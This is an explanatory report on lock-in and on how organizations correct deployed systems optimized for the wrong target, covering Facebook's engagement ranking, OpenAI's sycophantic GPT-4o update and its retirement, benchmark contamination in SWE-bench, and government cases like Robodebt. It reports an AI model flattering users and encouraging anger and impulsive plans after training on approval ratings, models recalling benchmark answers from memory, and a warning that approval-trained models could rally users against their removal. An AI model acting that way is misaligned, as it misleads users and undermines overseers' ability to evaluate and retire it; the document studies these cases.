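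Other obstacles to switching would remain. An agent can copy someone's list of contacts to a new social network, but it cannot make the contacts join. A firm might transfer all its data to a new payroll provider in an afternoon, but it would still want to know who is responsible if the next tax filing is wrong. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect records of past disputes, legal responsibility and shared expectations to do more to keep users from switching than the work of migration. Their argument is theoretical too, and they note that platforms may try to block agents that act for users.

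In the earlier example of two standards, staying was sensible if moving cost each user 3. Suppose AI makes the labour of moving cheaper and cuts that cost to 0.5. Everyone would then be 1.5 better off if all moved, but nobody gains by moving until 42.5 percent of the others have. If AI reduces the cost of the work faster than it makes agreement easier, more old standards could become remediable inefficiencies.

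Agents may help with coordination by letting people use two services at once. A personal agent could post the same message on both networks and collect the replies. This works like a converter, so it could also make the last users slower to switch.

The market for language models offers many alternatives. The OECD counted 9 developers in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 percent. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight.

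These figures describe what suppliers offer, and the OECD gives no rates at which customers change models. People don't always switch to cheap alternatives. Most typists, for example, kept QWERTY even after computers made it easy to change keyboard layouts. A lower price per unit of text may not reduce the total bill, because agents use far more text per task. The OECD adds that security concerns could raise switching costs as agents become more deeply connected to a company's other systems.

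Changing suppliers is also easier to automate than changing targets. A bank that wants a new system to maximize the same closure rate can run the old and new systems on last year's complaints and compare the results. If the bank instead wants a system that solves customers' problems, matching the old results would be a bad sign. The bank also can't use its records to check whether problems were solved, because they show when each complaint was closed but not whether the customer got help.

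The bank could ask another AI system to judge, but Catalini and colleagues warn that similarly built systems may share blind spots. It could also phone a sample of customers. 1,000 calls of 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, and cheaper software would not speed up the customers' answers.

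## What happened when deployed systems had their targets changed

Facebook, OpenAI and several governments have each had to decide what to do about a deployed automated system that was optimizing for the wrong measure. Facebook's case is the best documented, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to journalists and US authorities in 2021.

### Facebook's points for interaction

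In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. That December, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company drew up a plan to rank the posts in each user's News Feed by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. He said that contact with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents that the company also acted because it feared users would eventually leave.

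Facebook gave each kind of response a number of points:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

It then adjusted the points according to how the people were connected. An angry face counted as much as a heart because, as Nieman Lab (2021) explains, the company took any reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression than a like would. Suppose a puppy photo gets 100 likes and two long comments, which makes 160 points. A post insulting a political party gets 20 likes, ten angry faces and ten long comments, which makes 370.

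In tests in August 2018, the new ranking did much of what Facebook wanted. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive things publishers produced were spreading furthest. He had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic. But in April 2019 Facebook's own researchers reported something similar from Poland, where one party's staff estimated that they had raised the share of negative posts from half to 80 percent because of the new ranking.

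By then, Facebook employees were proposing corrections. One data scientist wanted to limit "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. His colleagues later focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for health and civic information reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

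In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Downstream MSI was meant to increase interactions, so weakening it would probably reduce them. Zuckerberg would therefore accept the change only if the new system did about as well on the existing target.

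Corrections that did not reduce engagement were more likely to succeed. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The Washington Post later reported that users were as active as before and saw less misinformation.

In August 2021, three years after the first warnings, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the company now thought the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. User surveys had pushed the company in this direction, as had criticism after the attack on the US Capitol that January.

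It is less clear how much harm the formula did. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In an experiment during the 2020 election, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, the simplest replacement for the formula, for three months. Those users spent less time on Facebook and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. So there is good evidence that publishers and parties adapted to the formula, but much weaker evidence that it changed what voters think.

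Since 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on a profile of the user, but it has not removed the engagement target. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to make that option easier to find and to stop switching people back to the default. In the United States, lawsuits over harm to young users reached trial in early 2026, but they concern the design of the service as a whole, and an award of damages does not set rules for how a company ranks posts. Predicted engagement still plays a large part in Facebook's default feed. After earlier cutting back on political content, Meta said in January 2025 that it would recommend more of it again.

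### An update withdrawn in four days

OpenAI corrected a faulty version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, much faster. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged some users' anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company thinks this signal and some other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

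Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated evaluations looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between its metrics and the testers' impressions, and it chose the metrics. The user trial could not have reliably exposed the sycophancy, because it measured the same sort of approval that the new signal rewarded.

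By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The restoration required no action from ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The rollback changed only the deployed model, one of the five layers that a correction might have to reach. Nobody had to write a better target, because the old version was still available. OpenAI promised to test later updates for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers were favourable, but it did not promise to stop using approval data, which it described as often useful.

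### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5, for most ChatGPT users. Many protested on social media under the tag #keep4o. The company changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work, with some posts doing both. The users who depended on it for work had made complementary investments, such as learning the model's quirks and writing instructions that suited it. One user who worked with it in a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. Many others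 objected mainly to having no choice.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest tag are unlikely to be typical users. They still got what they wanted, at least for a time. OpenAI alone controlled the model, but these users were paying customers who could cancel.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had earlier restored the model for subscribers because they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and because they preferred its warmth. The company had since added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models. Like a converter, these settings preserved some of what people would lose by moving. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be half a million people out of 500 million. That percentage understates the model's popularity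 among people who had the option, since only subscribers could choose it.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default. OpenAI also changed the service between the model's return and its retirement. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Users could still choose GPT-4o, but another model could now answer in some of the conversations where GPT-4o's manner mattered most.

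Organizations had more ways to delay. OpenAI lets them use older models for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Developers who had built GPT-4o into their own software could also keep using it after February. However, Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the version that followed ChatGPT's updates, and that the newest remaining fixed version dated from November 2024.

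Unlike earlier cases of lock-in, the protest raises the possibility that a model optimized to respond to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its removal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning to this effect. If the warning is right, a company that trains a model for approval also gains people who will sincerely defend the result, without any plan on the model's part.

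The evidence for this is thin. The users were not defending the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, and nobody has shown that approval signals caused their attachment. People have also grieved for companion apps that companies changed or closed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats the protest as grief, not a rational assessment of what the new models could do. Wu collected 61,846 posts from a longer period (August 2025 to March 2026) and found that some users valued a relationship that had formed over time, while others judged that the replacement was inadequate or that the company had behaved unreasonably.

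### A benchmark and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a set of 500 problems that developers use to compare AI models. Each problem requires a model to repair a fault in a real open-source program, and the model succeeds if the repaired program passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older set. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects it to the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model has dangerous abilities. Other developers also published their scores, which gave the benchmark a network effect.

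By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had not consistently solved, with at least six engineers examining each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the problem did not describe.

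Those 82 problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score 83.6 percent. To score much higher, a model would need lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the answers. OpenAI got its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce details of problems or of the original repairs from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

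OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It could change its own reports without anyone's consent, but it could not stop others from using the benchmark. No one seems to have publicly resisted. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since leaked answers can make rivals' models look better than they are. Whatever the motive, the tests have faults that other people can check.

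OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organization, moved its public dashboard to it as well. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as inspired by the original design but harder and broader, with 731 public problems in several programming languages. Like the original, it took its problems and many of its tests from the histories of existing programs. Programmers had written each of those tests to check one particular change.

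The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 problems (34.1 percent) broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 (27.4 percent). The company settled on an estimate of about 30 percent. In July 2026 it retracted its recommendation from five months earlier.

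If 30 percent of the problems are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points to a score of 80.3, so the best model must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. This is possible partly because some tests accepted incomplete repairs. The errors could raise or lower a score, so adding a few points to the total would not correct it.

SWE-bench Pro was another measure of the same kind, and it failed in much the same way. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to build benchmarks for the purpose. It also points to GDPval, in which professionals write private tasks and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. This is closer to a different kind of measure, because a reviewer can accept a good answer that the task's author did not foresee. But human review is expensive, and the April update to GPT-4o shows that a model can learn to please its judges. AI agents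 did much of the checking in the second audit, so faults in benchmarks are becoming cheaper to find, which helps reformers.

Facebook's corrections mostly adjusted the weights in a count of interactions, so they too replaced one measure with a similar one. After the sycophantic update, OpenAI added another measure, a test for sycophancy, but also allowed staff to stop a launch based on their own judgement rather than a measure.

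### Governments that switched systems off

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled automated decision systems. Eighteen were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that came before any known use. Of the other 43 systems, public bodies stopped three during development, nine after a trial and 31, or more than 70 percent, after the systems were already making or informing real decisions.

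Most cancellations had several causes:

| Reason for cancellation | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical reporting in the press | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A critical government review | 12 |

The most common reason for ending a system was the agency's doubts about its effectiveness, which suggests that many owners act on evidence of failure. But outside pressure often accompanied those doubts. Among the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had received investigative or critical press coverage.

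*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, including private ones. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, usually by choice. When a court or other authority forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care. Publicity could work much faster. Oregon's human services department had used a tool to screen reports of child abuse for four years, but stopped two weeks after an Associated Press article.

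Some owners repaired their systems rather than abandoning them. After outside researchers found flaws in a model for predicting sepsis, Epic, the medical software company that made it, rebuilt the model with different inputs and a different target outcome.

The clearest case of a quick return to human judgement was in Britain. In August 2020, after the pandemic had forced exams to be cancelled, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed for school leavers, partly according to each school's past results. Students protested, and within four days of publishing the A-level results the authorities let them have their teachers' grades instead. Like OpenAI in April 2025, the authorities already had something to go back to. They could also correct decisions already made, whereas Johnson and colleagues found that most owners did not reconsider the harmful decisions their systems had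 produced, such as rejected job applications.

### Robodebt and the systems nobody stopped

These studies cannot show how often people correct a faulty system. If owners corrected half of all faulty systems within a year and never corrected the rest, someone who studied only the corrections would conclude that correction takes a year at most. Johnson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including 16 systems that were still in use, such as one that allocates cash assistance in Jordan. But they chose cases with plenty of public documents and counted a product as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it, so their count of 24 abandoned systems out of 40 is not a success rate. Both studies also omit systems whose faults nobody discovered.

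Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted for nearly four years after its faults could have been known. From 2016 the government used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would assume an income of 1,000 dollars every fortnight and conclude that the person had been overpaid.

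Recipients then had to prove that they did not owe the money. Redden and colleagues describe how the scheme continued despite official reviews, press coverage, legal challenges and evidence of severe distress. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that using averages this way was inconsistent with the law. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in court. In May 2020, it promised to refund 721 million dollars.

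The government had counted on the scheme to save well over a billion dollars. A false debt that someone paid counted toward that target the same as a real one, so errors improved the scheme's measured results. The people charged false debts could not switch to another provider. Something similar happened in Michigan between 2013 and 2015, when a system wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud.

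### What goes with a quick correction

| Case | When people noticed | When someone acted | Who could decide | Who resisted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's MSI | Summer 2018 | Spring 2020 for health and civic posts, August 2021 for more political content | Facebook | Zuckerberg, if a fix lowered MSI | Some weights |
| GPT-4o update | Testers before launch, the company by 27 April 2025 | 27 to 29 April 2025 | OpenAI | Nobody on record | The old version returned |
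| GPT-4o itself | Known sycophancy risks before April 2025 | August 2025, reversed, then February 2026 | OpenAI | Some paying users | Newer models replaced it |
| SWE-bench Verified | By February 2026 | February 2026 | Each developer, for its own reports | Nobody on record | OpenAI moved to a similar benchmark, then withdrew its support for that one too |
| British exam grades | August 2020 | August 2020 | Ministers and exam authorities | The authorities, briefly | Teachers' grades replaced the algorithm's |
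| Robodebt | 2014 inside government, by early 2017 in public | November 2019 | The Australian government | The government | It stopped using averages alone and refunded debts |

The owners that were slow to change would have lost something they were counting, engagement for Facebook and budget savings for the Australian government. OpenAI gave up little by dropping a benchmark on which scores had nearly stopped rising. Authority does not explain the difference in speed. Facebook could have changed its formula as easily as OpenAI changed GPT-4o, and the Australian government could have stopped sending demands without anyone else's agreement.

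The organizations that corrected course quickly also had an acceptable fallback. OpenAI could return to the previous version of its model, and the British authorities could use the teachers' grades. Facebook could have returned to its earlier ranking, but users had been drifting away under it. OpenAI also dropped SWE-bench Verified quickly, but it still had no benchmark to recommend in July because it had no sound replacement.

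How easily people could see the problem also mattered. Anyone could recognize flattery in a single conversation, and students could compare their grades with what their teachers had proposed, but a Facebook user could not see that parties in Poland had changed their tone to suit a formula. Seeing the problem was not enough for people who received Robodebt letters. They knew at once that the debts were wrong, but they had less influence than ChatGPT's subscribers, who could cancel. Subscribers did not always use that influence in favour of correction, since they also got OpenAI to bring back a model it was trying to retire.

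These differences come from a handful of cases, and they overlap. The quickest correction, to the April update, had nearly all the advantages, so we cannot tell from it which one was essential. It also came before anyone had time to depend on the faulty version, which was in full use for about three days. By contrast, people had been using GPT-4o for 15 months when OpenAI tried to remove it altogether, and the company needed another six months to finish.
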